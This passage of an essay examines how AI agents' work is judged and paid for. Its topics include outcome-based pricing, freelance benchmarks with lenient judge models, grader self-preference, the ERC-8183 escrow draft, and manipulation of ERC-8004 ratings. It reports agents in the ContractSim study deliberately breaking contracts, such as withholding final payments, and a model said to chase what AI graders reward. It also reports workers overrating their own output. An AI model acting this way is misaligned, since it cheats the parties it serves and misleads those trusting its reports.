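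In the other 44, the model's estimate was too low, and in 29 of these the assistant had not solved the problem. One customer, whose order had arrived incomplete, gave a 5 where the model had estimated a 2, though the assistant had only recorded the details. If the business pays for solved problems, this customer's rating is also misleading, because the missing item still hadn't arrived.

Excluding all these large errors raises the correlation to 0.914. Hong and Potteiger acknowledge that this doesn't validate the method, because they found the errors by looking at the customers' ratings. A business that needs estimates for unrated conversations can't identify errors this way.

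The other main finding is that estimated satisfaction was lower for unrated conversations than for rated ones, averaging 2.91 compared with 3.62. If that is right, surveys made the company look considerably better than it was. But both averages are the model's estimates, and nobody could check the lower one because those customers gave no ratings.

Both studies come from Dimension Labs, a company whose platform produced the estimates. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) reports a similar test on 9,977 baseball fans, in which GPT-4.1 estimated each fan's score using only their written comment about a game. Two-thirds of the estimates were within one point of the fan's own score, but the average estimate was about one point too low. One fan gave the day a 10, and the model estimated a 5. People often write about what went wrong and leave out what they enjoyed and their affection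 for the team.

Intercom also sells an estimate of this kind. Fin's *Understand customer experience at scale with the CX Score* argues that surveys attract extreme opinions and that customers often rate AI support more harshly than human support. The second criticism of surveys deserves some caution, because Intercom sells AI support and the harsher ratings may be accurate.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

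In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one. They gave the example of teachers, who might neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking if they were paid according to their pupils' test scores.

In a simple version of their model, a worker spends *t*₁ hours on the measured task and *t*₂ hours on the unmeasured one, and receives

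pay = *w* + *αt*₁,

where *w* is a fixed wage and *α* is the bonus for each hour of measured work. The worker cares about the total hours, *t*₁ + *t*₂, but finds neither task more tiring than the other. Moving an hour to the measured task brings in an extra *α* at no cost. With any bonus at all, therefore, the worker abandons the unmeasured task. Without one, the worker has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. The model assumes that people will do some work for a fixed wage. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the employer should pay no bonus, even if it can measure the other part perfectly.

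Intercom measures whether a customer stops asking Fin for help, but not whether the problem is solved. More accurate answers improve both results, so the conflict between them is milder than in the model. But suppose Intercom could either improve Fin's answers, so that three more customers in every 100 get help, or make the option to speak to a person harder to find, so that five more give up silently. Improving the answers would bring in an extra $2.97 per 100 customers, while making the option harder to find would bring in $4.95.

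Nothing Intercom has published suggests that it does this. Fin escalates frustrated customers by default, which costs Intercom revenue, and the pricing page includes instructions for escalating more of them. The incentive remains, as it would for an evaluator paid only for approvals. It is larger when Fin screens potential buyers for a business's sales team. Sher lists a price of $9.99 when Fin decides that a prospect meets the business's criteria and $0.99 when it decides otherwise.

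### The case for charging by result

Other ways of charging create worse incentives in some respects. A seller that charges per message earns more from a long, confused conversation than from a short, helpful one. One that charges per conversation earns the same whether or not the agent helps. One that charges per seat, or for each employee who uses the software, loses revenue if its agent is good enough to reduce the number of employees a customer needs. O'Reilly told Stripe that a business with 1,000 support employees might eventually need only 200, which would shrink Intercom's revenue from seats just as Fin became more valuable.

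Charging by result also moves risk to the seller. In early 2023, O'Reilly said, businesses were reluctant to pay for an agent that might not work. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom priced a resolution at $0.99 even though it expected each one to cost $1.21. Even when it loses money on each resolution, Intercom could still gain by exaggerating its success, because it has already paid for the computing by the time it counts the outcome, and each additional conversation it counts brings in $0.99.

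Holmström and Milgrom's argument for a flat wage applies less well to software. A salaried employee may take pride in solving a customer's problem, but a seller paid a fixed monthly fee saves money whenever its agent does less. The seller would keep quality up mainly for fear of losing the contract. That fear also restrains a seller who charges by result, provided the business can tell when the service is poor.

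The argument for charging by result over other pricing methods is therefore fairly convincing, but it doesn't settle who should count the results. A business could accept Fin's $0.99 price and negotiate a better way to count resolutions. For example, it could check its own email and telephone records for the two weeks after each assumed resolution, and ask for a refund if the customer raised the same problem again. This wouldn't require anyone to answer a survey, though it would still miss customers who gave up and took their business elsewhere.

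## Freelance and professional work: would the client accept it?

A client who commissions a logo or a floor plan can inspect the files before paying. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark that measures how often an AI agent's work would pass that inspection. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it from 240 freelance projects, including animated advertisements, 3D models of jewellery, architectural plans and music.

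*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes projects that came mostly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of past work. Each project has a brief, any input files and the professional's finished version. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the brief and the input files but can't ask the client questions.

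Human evaluators then compare the agent's version with the professional's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. Three people assess each project independently, and the majority decides. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy one and still look unprofessional, especially in design. The evaluators therefore judge the work as a whole and write down their reasons. If the professional left out something minor, the agent is allowed to leave it out too.

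The reasonable client standard is close to the reasonable person standard in contract law, and nobody asked the original clients what they thought of the agents' work. A client who honestly disliked a logo might refuse it even if all three evaluators would accept it. The index also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

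In 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. A reviewer could identify many of the failures without making a subjective judgment. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and some videos lasted seconds when the brief specified minutes.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work was bad enough to reject, so they would have agreed almost as often by chance. Two evaluators who each independently accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2% of the time.

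The researchers' audits are better evidence. The researchers rechecked every acceptance, and two of them reassessed a random sample of 50 projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. But a sample of 50 can't rule out a false rejection rate as high as 5.8%. For the best agent, that could mean up to 14 wrongly rejected projects, compared with six that the evaluators accepted.

### An automated judge that accepted too much

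Human evaluation becomes expensive as agents improve, so the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also introduces a judge model. The judge is an agent that opens both versions in real applications, inspects them as a client would and decides whether the client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned it on work by four older models, setting its threshold to accept about the same share as people had (3.3%). They then used the same threshold to judge work by two models that were not used in the tuning.

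| | People accepted | Judge accepted | Acceptable share of the judge's acceptances, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 15/43 = 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 20/45 = 44% |

The project counts are calculated on the assumption that all 240 projects were included, which fits the percentages. The last column shows the best case, in which the judge accepted every project that people accepted. Even then, 25 of the 45 Opus 4.8 projects it accepted were false acceptances. At the median price of $200, a buyer who relied on this judge would have paid $9,000, including at least $5,000 for work a reasonable client would refuse. That second amount would be higher if the judge also rejected some of the good work.

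The tuning could not have prevented this, because it matched only the number of acceptances. A judge that accepts 33 deliverables out of 1,000 has the right total even if people rejected all 33. The researchers could raise the threshold until the judge accepted 8.33% of Opus 4.8's work, but they know that figure only because people have already assessed the work. The next model might need another adjustment.

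People also assessed Claude Fable 5 and accepted 15.8% of its work, the highest rate the Center reports. That is lower than the 18.8% the judge gave Opus 4.8, a much weaker model on this benchmark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested those two later models and four others on the group's own work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee.

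### A picture of a bathroom

One project required a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements. Architects usually make such images by building a 3D model of the room and using software to calculate how it would look. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures.

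Whether the picture came from the 3D model is a question of fact, and anyone who opens the file can see that it didn't. The Center argues that a judge that can't reliably operate the software won't make this check, so it has the same weakness as the agents it assesses. The Center uses the bathroom as an example and doesn't report the judge's verdict on it.

If this explanation is right, judges should improve as models get better at using professional software. A buyer could also avoid some of the difficulty by requiring the 3D file and having a program render its own image from the same viewpoint.

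Other flaws would remain, such as those in Fable 5's design for an engagement ring. It looked much better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude. A program could measure the prongs, but it would need a jeweller's standard to identify which shapes look crude.

The judge also had a professional's finished version to compare with each deliverable. An ordinary buyer's agent wouldn't have this advantage, because a client who commissions something new has only the brief.

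### Ranking workers and paying them

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. This is limited evidence because the test seems to have covered only six models, but the judge placed both newer models well above the rest.

A judge can rank workers well and still be a poor basis for payment. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good work and 12% of bad work, and two agents each complete 1,000 jobs:

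| | Good jobs | Good jobs accepted | Bad jobs accepted | Total accepted | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 90 | 108 | 198 | 55% |
| Agent B | 200 | 180 | 96 | 276 | 35% |

Agent B gets more acceptances, so the ranking is correct. The judge makes roughly the same number of mistakes in each agent's favour, and these largely cancel out in a comparison of the totals. But a client pays for one job at a time, and a client who pays agent A whenever the judge accepts its work will pay for bad work more often than good.

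A marketplace could therefore use this judge to decide which agent to recommend, but it would need more evidence before releasing payment for a particular job.

### Experts who prefer different work

For OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation then ranked the quality of unlabelled responses, some produced by people and some by AI models. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86, nearly a quarter of the $361 it would cost to have a professional do the task. OpenAI therefore trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, for a set of 220 tasks.

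The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Each verdict counts as 1 if the AI's version is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between verdicts *a* and *b* is then

agreement = 1 − |*a* − *b*|,

so an expert who calls a tie half agrees with one who prefers the AI's version. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

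It is tempting to treat 71% as the highest score a grader could reach, but it isn't. Suppose that for each task most experts would prefer one version, that each expert independently chooses it with probability *q*, and that there are no ties. Two experts agree if both choose that version or both choose the other:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.708, which gives *q* ≈ 0.82.

A grader that always chose the version most experts prefer would agree with a randomly chosen expert 82% of the time. If the real grader makes that choice with probability *g*, then

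*gq* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *q*) = 0.657, which gives *g* ≈ 0.74.

On these assumptions, the grader picks the majority's choice 74% of the time and an individual expert picks it 82%, a gap of eight points instead of five.

This treats the majority's preference as the correct answer. That standard is reasonable for a company that wants a report most of its readers will like, but it would be wrong for someone ordering a portrait.

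### Acceptance and preference

The Remote Labor Index reports 94% agreement on whether work is good enough to accept, while GDPval reports 71% agreement on which version is better. Because these are different questions, the gap doesn't show that freelance work is easier to judge than other professional work.

Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators both kinds of question. When evaluators compared two agents' versions of a project, they could choose either version or call a tie. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and chose opposite versions 5.9% of the time. The other 37.2% of the time, one chose a version and the other called a tie. GDPval's formula counts such cases as half an agreement, so the equivalent score is 56.9 + 37.2/2 = 75.5%, much closer to GDPval's 71% than to 94%.

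OpenAI's experts also re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's version. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings, acceptable but weaker than the professional's in nearly half, and better than the professional's in 23%. A client who refused to pay for any work that lost such a comparison would therefore reject a lot of usable work.

Mazeika and colleagues expect their evaluators to agree less often as agents improve. The evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether the work was acceptable, partly because so many deliverables had obvious faults. Once files open properly and videos are the right length, more decisions will depend on finer points, and experts often disagree about those, as maintainers did about code.

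### A judge and a worker built on the same model

OpenAI's grader came closest to matching the experts' level of agreement on work by other companies' models, and did worse on work by OpenAI's own more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier research by Arjun Panickssery and others, who found that language models tend to favour their own output, which researchers call self-preference.

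A model might recognise its own style and rate it highly. A simpler possibility is that a grader based on GPT-5 may miss the same flaws that GPT-5 missed when doing the work, such as an overlapping caption on a slide. In both cases, the supplier benefits if the buyer's judge uses the same model as the supplier.

Using a judge from another company should reduce self-preference, though different models also share some weaknesses, as they did when answering questions about pictures. Self-preference probably isn't the main reason the Remote Labor Index's judge was too lenient, since it overrated both OpenAI's model and Anthropic's by a wide margin.

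The grader's 65.7% figure also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which it often couldn't assess. Some required internet access, and others required software written in a language other than Python. The grader also struggled with sounds other than speech. A commercial judge would need to recognise such jobs and pass them to a person. OpenAI doesn't consider its grader a full substitute for experts.

### Judging research before anyone does it

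A client sometimes has to choose between plans before any work exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

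Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49%. But when a researcher felt strongly confident after a discussion, agreement was 68%.

Baig and colleagues therefore built the benchmark from these confident judgements, keeping only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. A more conventional estimate, which covers only 50 of the pairs, is 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. The margin of error for each model is about ten points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

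These are the clearer cases. Across all the proposals, the researchers agreed so rarely that they had hardly any common preference for a model to learn.

The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 32% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, both researchers found the text confusing, or one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading or better information could resolve these disagreements. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, which an experiment might settle. But in 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, and more facts wouldn't show that either was mistaken. The remaining cases involved unclear questions or other causes.

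The models also made mistakes that no expert opinion would justify. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's estimate of which one the researcher preferred by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. This factor decided 42% of their verdicts when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

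Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers. But its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. This matters for commissioned work because a client comparing bids is comparing answers to the same brief.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes for each proposal and that the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The ten-minute figure is about right, since the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. More time might have raised both the researchers' agreement and the models' scores.

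Models do much better at a related skill when measured results decide the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem, though the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37). Designing an experiment differs from judging someone else's proposal, but an agent that runs an experiment finds out whether its idea worked, whereas the models in TASTE had to predict a researcher's opinion.

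### Critics that work before delivery

A model that isn't reliable enough to release a payment can still help improve the work. For its newer tests, the Center for AI Safety paired each worker agent with a critic, because workers tended to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief. The worker then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The budget is normally $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5. The Center says this improved the results, but it gives no separate figure for the critic's contribution.

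Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI found that even telling a model to check its own work helps. They instructed GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and look at every page before submitting. It then inspected its work visually in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Experts preferred its work five percentage points more often. The researchers also had a GPT-5 judge choose the best of four attempts, which only requires the judge to compare them.

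Mistakes do less harm at this stage. If a critic complains about something that was fine, the worker wastes some time on another revision. If it misses a fault, the client can still find it on delivery, but if a judge that controls payment misses the same fault, the supplier has already been paid.

However, using an AI critic can make a later automated verdict less reliable. A worker that revises until the critic approves may learn to produce what AI models rate highly, and a similar judge will probably rate it highly too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He describes the model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

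This may also help explain why the Remote Labor Index's judge overrated the newer models. Their work had been through a critic, and if the older models' work hadn't, the judge's threshold came from deliverables that no AI had already approved. The Center doesn't suggest this explanation but could test it by running the judge on the same model's work with and without a critic.

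## Escrow between AI agents: one evaluator decides

A client who pays into escrow hands the money to a neutral party or program, which holds it until a verdict releases it to the supplier or returns it to the client. ERC-8183 is a draft standard for doing this with a smart contract on Ethereum, so that agents can hire each other without a marketplace in between. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, proposed it in February 2026. (ERC stands for Ethereum Request for Comments.)

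A single evaluator decides where the money for each job goes. An evaluator as lenient as the Remote Labor Index's judge model would release many payments for bad work.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose a café's agent (the client) hires a design agent (the provider) to draw a logo for $100. The client creates the job with a written description, an expiry date and the evaluator's address, which is the account that identifies a participant on the blockchain. From then on, the job is always in one of six states:

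| State | What has happened | Who can act next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The client has created the job | Either side can propose a price; the client can pay it in or cancel |
| Funded | The contract holds the $100 | The provider can submit work; the evaluator can reject the job |
| Submitted | The provider has submitted the logo | Only the evaluator can approve or reject it |
| Completed | The evaluator approved, and the contract paid the provider, minus any fees | Nobody |
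| Rejected | The client cancelled early or the evaluator rejected; any money went back to the client | Nobody |
| Expired | The deadline passed and someone triggered the refund | Nobody |

Once the job is funded, the client can't take the money back before the deadline, which protects a provider who has started work. But the provider can't release the payment. If the evaluator never answers, the client can get a full refund after the deadline, even if the logo is perfect.

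The refund is paid only if someone claims it. In the reference code, a sample program published with the draft, the evaluator can still approve the work after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund. If a late approval and a refund claim are both submitted, the one the blockchain records first takes effect.

Under the draft, a rejection is final, so to try again the client has to create a new job and deposit the money again. In *ERC-8183: Agentic Commerce*, a thread about the draft on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one participant suggested letting a rejected job reopen, since a minor revision might have been enough.

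### The same record for a proof and a logo

The evaluator can be the client, a third party or another program. A program suits a job such as a long calculation, for which the provider can supply a zero-knowledge proof, data showing that it did the calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The program checks the proof and approves the job.

For the logo, the evaluator might be a judge model that assesses the typeface. The contract treats its approval the same way. It checks that the instruction came from the evaluator's address, then pays. The evaluator can attach a reason, but this is optional and often just a hash, a short code computed from a file. Because altering the file changes the hash, it can later show which file the evaluator meant, but it can't show whether the logo was good.

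Crapis and colleagues warn that "a malicious evaluator can complete or reject arbitrarily" and that ERC-8183 has no "dispute resolution or arbitration". The evaluator resembles the architect who certifies a builder's repairs, but a court can set aside the opinion of an architect who never inspected the work. A provider under ERC-8183 would have to find a remedy outside the contract, perhaps against someone it knows only as an address.

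Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, ran the unmodified escrow on a local copy of Ethereum. Each job was to compute a document's hash, which anyone can check by repeating the calculation. The researchers scripted the evaluators' behaviour, including wrong approvals and silence, so the results show what the contract allows, not how often evaluators behave this way.

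| Who controls the verdict | Bad submissions paid | Good submissions paid |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever holds the evaluator's address | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A checking program that its operator has to start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, which the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The checking program stopped every wrong payment, but half of the good work went unpaid until providers could start the check themselves. Letting providers start the check works well for a hash but doesn't help with a logo, because there is no program to check it.

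The researchers also had 14 models judge the helpfulness of 120 chatbot answers, a more subjective task. People had already rated the answers from 0 to 4, with 24 answers at each score. An answer counted as good if people had given it at least 3. Qwen3.6 Plus approved 23 of the 48 good answers and 16 of the 72 weaker ones, so 41% of its approvals were false. Qwen3.5 2B, a much smaller model, approved 57 of the weaker answers. When the researchers passed these verdicts to the escrow, it followed every one.

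Many of the models were small, and some of the false approvals may reflect the narrow difference between a 2 and a 3. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the standard doesn't require one.

Some evaluators did not always give a usable verdict. GLM-5.3 gave none for 39 of the 120 answers, almost always because it reached its length limit before giving a score. In the escrow, each of these jobs expired and the client got a refund. Across all the evaluators, reading badly formatted scores more leniently turned 91 expired jobs into 67 payments and 24 rejections, although the models' outputs had not changed. A provider can also try to sway a judge model through the way it writes its submission.

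### An evaluator that earns more by approving

The reference code includes an optional evaluator fee, set as a percentage of the price. The contract pays this fee when the evaluator approves the work. When the evaluator rejects it, the client gets the whole price back and the evaluator gets nothing.

Suppose the fee on the $100 logo is $2, a proper inspection costs the evaluator $0.50 in computing, and 40% of submissions are bad. An honest evaluator earns an average of 0.6 × $2 − $0.50 = $0.70 per job, while one that approves every submission without inspecting it earns $2.

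The fear of losing future business might keep the evaluator honest. Let *f* be the fee, *c* the cost of an inspection and *p* the share of work that is bad. If someone discovers a false approval with probability *d*, and the evaluator then loses business worth *F*, honest inspection pays better when

*dF* > *f* + *c*/*p*.

In this example, the right-hand side is $3.25. With a 10% chance of discovery, the evaluator would need more than $32.50 of future business at risk, which is what it earns from about 46 honest jobs. If only 5% of submissions were bad, the right-hand side would rise to $12. Careful inspection is therefore harder to sustain when most work is good, because the evaluator rarely finds a bad submission.

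Paying the same fee for either verdict would remove *f* from the condition. The evaluator would no longer lose money by rejecting bad work, but it could still save $0.50 by not checking the work.

A client that acts as its own evaluator has the opposite incentive. It can look at the finished logo, reject it and get its money back. Under *Mattei*, a buyer who does this must be genuinely dissatisfied, but the smart contract has no such condition.

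The provider may also secretly control the evaluator through a second address. A participant in the Ethereum Magicians thread pointed out that the client would then lose its money while the blockchain showed an ordinary completed job. A contract can check that the two addresses are different, but not that different people control them. The client normally chooses the evaluator, so the provider would have to get the client to pick the one it controls. It could do this by flooding the market with fake evaluators, which *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists as a risk alongside bribery.

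### Changing a reputation for a few cents

For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues suggest relying on evaluators' reputations or requiring them to put down a deposit. They recommend recording reputations with ERC-8004, a related standard that launched on Ethereum in January 2026. The standard gives each agent an identity on the blockchain and lets other participants rate it.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

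The ratings were very easy to manipulate. Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate it, without having hired it, and the owner can get around this by using another address. ERC-8004 also sets almost no limit on the size of a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *τ* with a single rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

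The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but the typical agent would still need only one extra perfect score to reach an average of 90. The median cost of posting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

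At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no proof of payment or link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also traced which address had first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged reviewers who shared a source as probably coordinated:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

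Strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange may share a source, so a shared source doesn't prove collusion. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like the work of software than of independent customers.

The designers of ERC-8004 expected users to choose which reviewers to count and to use better scores worked out by other services, rather than trust a simple average. Xiong and colleagues reply that those services would still depend on the same unreliable ratings. They recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring evidence of a real transaction.

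Evidence of a transaction would make fake reviews more expensive, but two colluding agents could pay each other for imaginary jobs and get most of the money back. ERC-8183 would even help them, because Crapis and colleagues recommend counting each completed job in the provider's favour, and optionally in the evaluator's. A false acceptance can therefore improve the reputation of both the agent that did the bad work and the one that approved it. Better reputations can bring them more jobs and money, as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) also describes.

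### Deposits and random selection

An evaluator that has put down a deposit loses it if someone shows that it approved bad work. Sun and colleagues calculate how large the deposit must be to deter bribery. If an attacker would gain *g* from a false acceptance, *t* evaluators must approve, and each one that votes falsely loses its deposit with probability *q*, then each deposit *b* must satisfy

*b* > *g*/(*tq*).

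If a single evaluator can gain $100 from a dishonest verdict, the deposit must exceed $200 when the chance of a penalty, *q*, is 50%, and $5,000 when it is 2%. For the hash of a document, *q* can be close to 1, because anyone can repeat the calculation and prove the evaluator wrong. But nobody can prove that an evaluator didn't honestly like a logo, so *q* is close to zero and no practical deposit is large enough.

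The penalty can also make evaluators too cautious. If they lose money for approving bad work but nothing for rejecting good work, they can protect their deposits by rejecting any work they are unsure about.

One developer in the thread built a version in which the contract picks the evaluator at random from those who have put down deposits, with better odds for larger deposits. Clients can no longer appoint themselves as evaluators, and a dishonest provider can't be sure of getting its own evaluator. But the contract chooses when the client pays in, before the provider submits anything. A provider that secretly held a fifth of the deposits would get its own evaluator about one time in five, and could submit rubbish on those jobs while doing honest work on the rest.

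Choosing the evaluator after submission would remove this advantage. The thread's participants also discussed picking again if the provider's own address is chosen, but that wouldn't catch a provider using a second address. A random choice may also give the logo to an evaluator that is good at checking code.

Using several evaluators for each job makes bribery harder, since an attacker has to pay more of them. It helps less with honest mistakes if the evaluators tend to make the same ones. If *n* evaluators are equally accurate and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is *ρ*, Sun and colleagues put the effective number of independent evaluators at

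*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With *ρ* = 0.3, nine evaluators are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 3.3. In the test on chatbot answers, Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 of the weaker answers. The researchers then required a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, to approve them too. Gemma approved 17, rejected none, and gave no usable verdict on the other two.

### The prospect of more business

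A client and provider who expect to work together again have a reason to behave well even if nobody checks. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model agents that sell answers and can pay to check them first. The buyer can't see whether the agent checked, but notices a wrong answer and leaves for good. Checking is worthwhile for the agent only if

*c* ≤ *δ*(*h*₀ − *h*)*V*,

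where *c* is the cost of checking, *h*₀ and *h* are the chances of a wrong answer without and with the check, and *V* is the value of keeping the customer. *δ* is how much the agent values the next period's income relative to this period's.

Suppose a $1 check cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 20% to 10%, and *δ* is 0.95. The agent will check only if the customer is worth at least $10.53 to it. If the two will never deal again, *δ* is effectively zero and the agent doesn't check. Many jobs between agents that find each other through a public registry could be one-off deals like this.

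The model also relies on the buyer noticing the mistake. A café owner can see that a logo is ugly, but may not discover for years that it copies another company's trademark. By then the provider may have abandoned its address and started again under a new one.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested how agents treat agreements that nothing forces them to keep. In their simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language and carry it out over 11 weeks. Ingredient prices can change, deliveries can fall short and food can spoil. The agents were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers told them simply to get the best result for themselves.

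The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but none of the contracts included a contingency clause, such as one lowering the payment if a delivery fell short. About 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. When the researchers suggested contingency clauses, the agents added them, but the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep. An evaluator judging a short delivery under one of the original contracts would find no clause that covered it, as with Hart's high-ash coal.

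To test contract performance separately, the researchers gave the agents 180 ready-made contracts and a partner programmed to keep its side as long as they kept theirs. The share of episodes in which the agent broke the contract first ranged from 16% for Gemini as a caterer to 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer. GPT-5.6 Sol typically waited until the caterer had delivered everything and then withheld the final payment. Agents broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty wasn't the main reason. In a preliminary AI-assisted reading of the agents' reasoning, 94% of the customers' breaches were classed as deliberate, compared with 56% of the caterers'.

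Telling the agents not to break the contract first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Even a caterer programmed to comply whenever it could broke 2.8% of its contracts, because of bad luck with supplies. But with both instructions, the caterers' profits fell well below those of the programmed caterer, so an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to leave the instructions out. The researchers only told the agents about future dealings, and agents may behave differently over a real series of contracts.

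Escrow would have prevented GPT-5.6 Sol's usual breach, because the contract would already have held the final payment. But if the customer was also the evaluator, it could still have avoided paying by rejecting the last delivery.

### How much agents have used ERC-8183

Real use appears to be small, and nobody seems to have published an independent count of completed jobs. Noda (2026), in *ERC-8183*, reports that agents have paid each other $3 million through the Agent Commerce Protocol, an earlier system from Virtuals Protocol, a company that helped develop the standard. The blockchain World Chain announced in March that it was adopting ERC-8183, according to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*, but the announcement doesn't show whether agents are using it there.

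QuickNode's *What is ERC-8183?* describes two implementations as already in production on Base. One, from ThoughtProof, requires three AI models to agree before it approves a job. QuickNode gives no job or payment figures for either implementation.

According to the forum thread, the version with randomly chosen evaluators ran on a test network, where the tokens have no real value. The developer said ThoughtProof was its first outside evaluator. One trial job between participants had a budget of 1 USDC, a token designed to be worth a dollar. In May the developer was still preparing for an outside audit before moving to a live network.

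Records of completed work are also scarce in ERC-8004, where jobs under ERC-8183 are supposed to leave ratings. Sun and colleagues searched the feedback for the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum. They could read 219 of the documents attached to the ratings, and none identified a particular job in the fields intended for that purpose.

One participant in the thread objected that ERC-8183 is ordinary escrow with "nothing especially 'agentic' about it". Another had run a similar system outside the blockchain since December 2025, with an AI coordinator as the evaluator. This participant said the hard part was building an evaluator that could reliably judge research, creative work and analysis, which the standard leaves to its users.

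## Arbitration in which a person must sign

Under ERC-8183, a provider may know the evaluator only as a blockchain address, whereas an arbitrator signs the decision by name. In arbitration, two parties agree to let a neutral outsider settle their dispute in private. The outsider's written decision, called an award, usually binds both sides, and a court will normally enforce it. (UMA's token holders do a similar job on Polymarket, but anyone can join them by buying tokens.)

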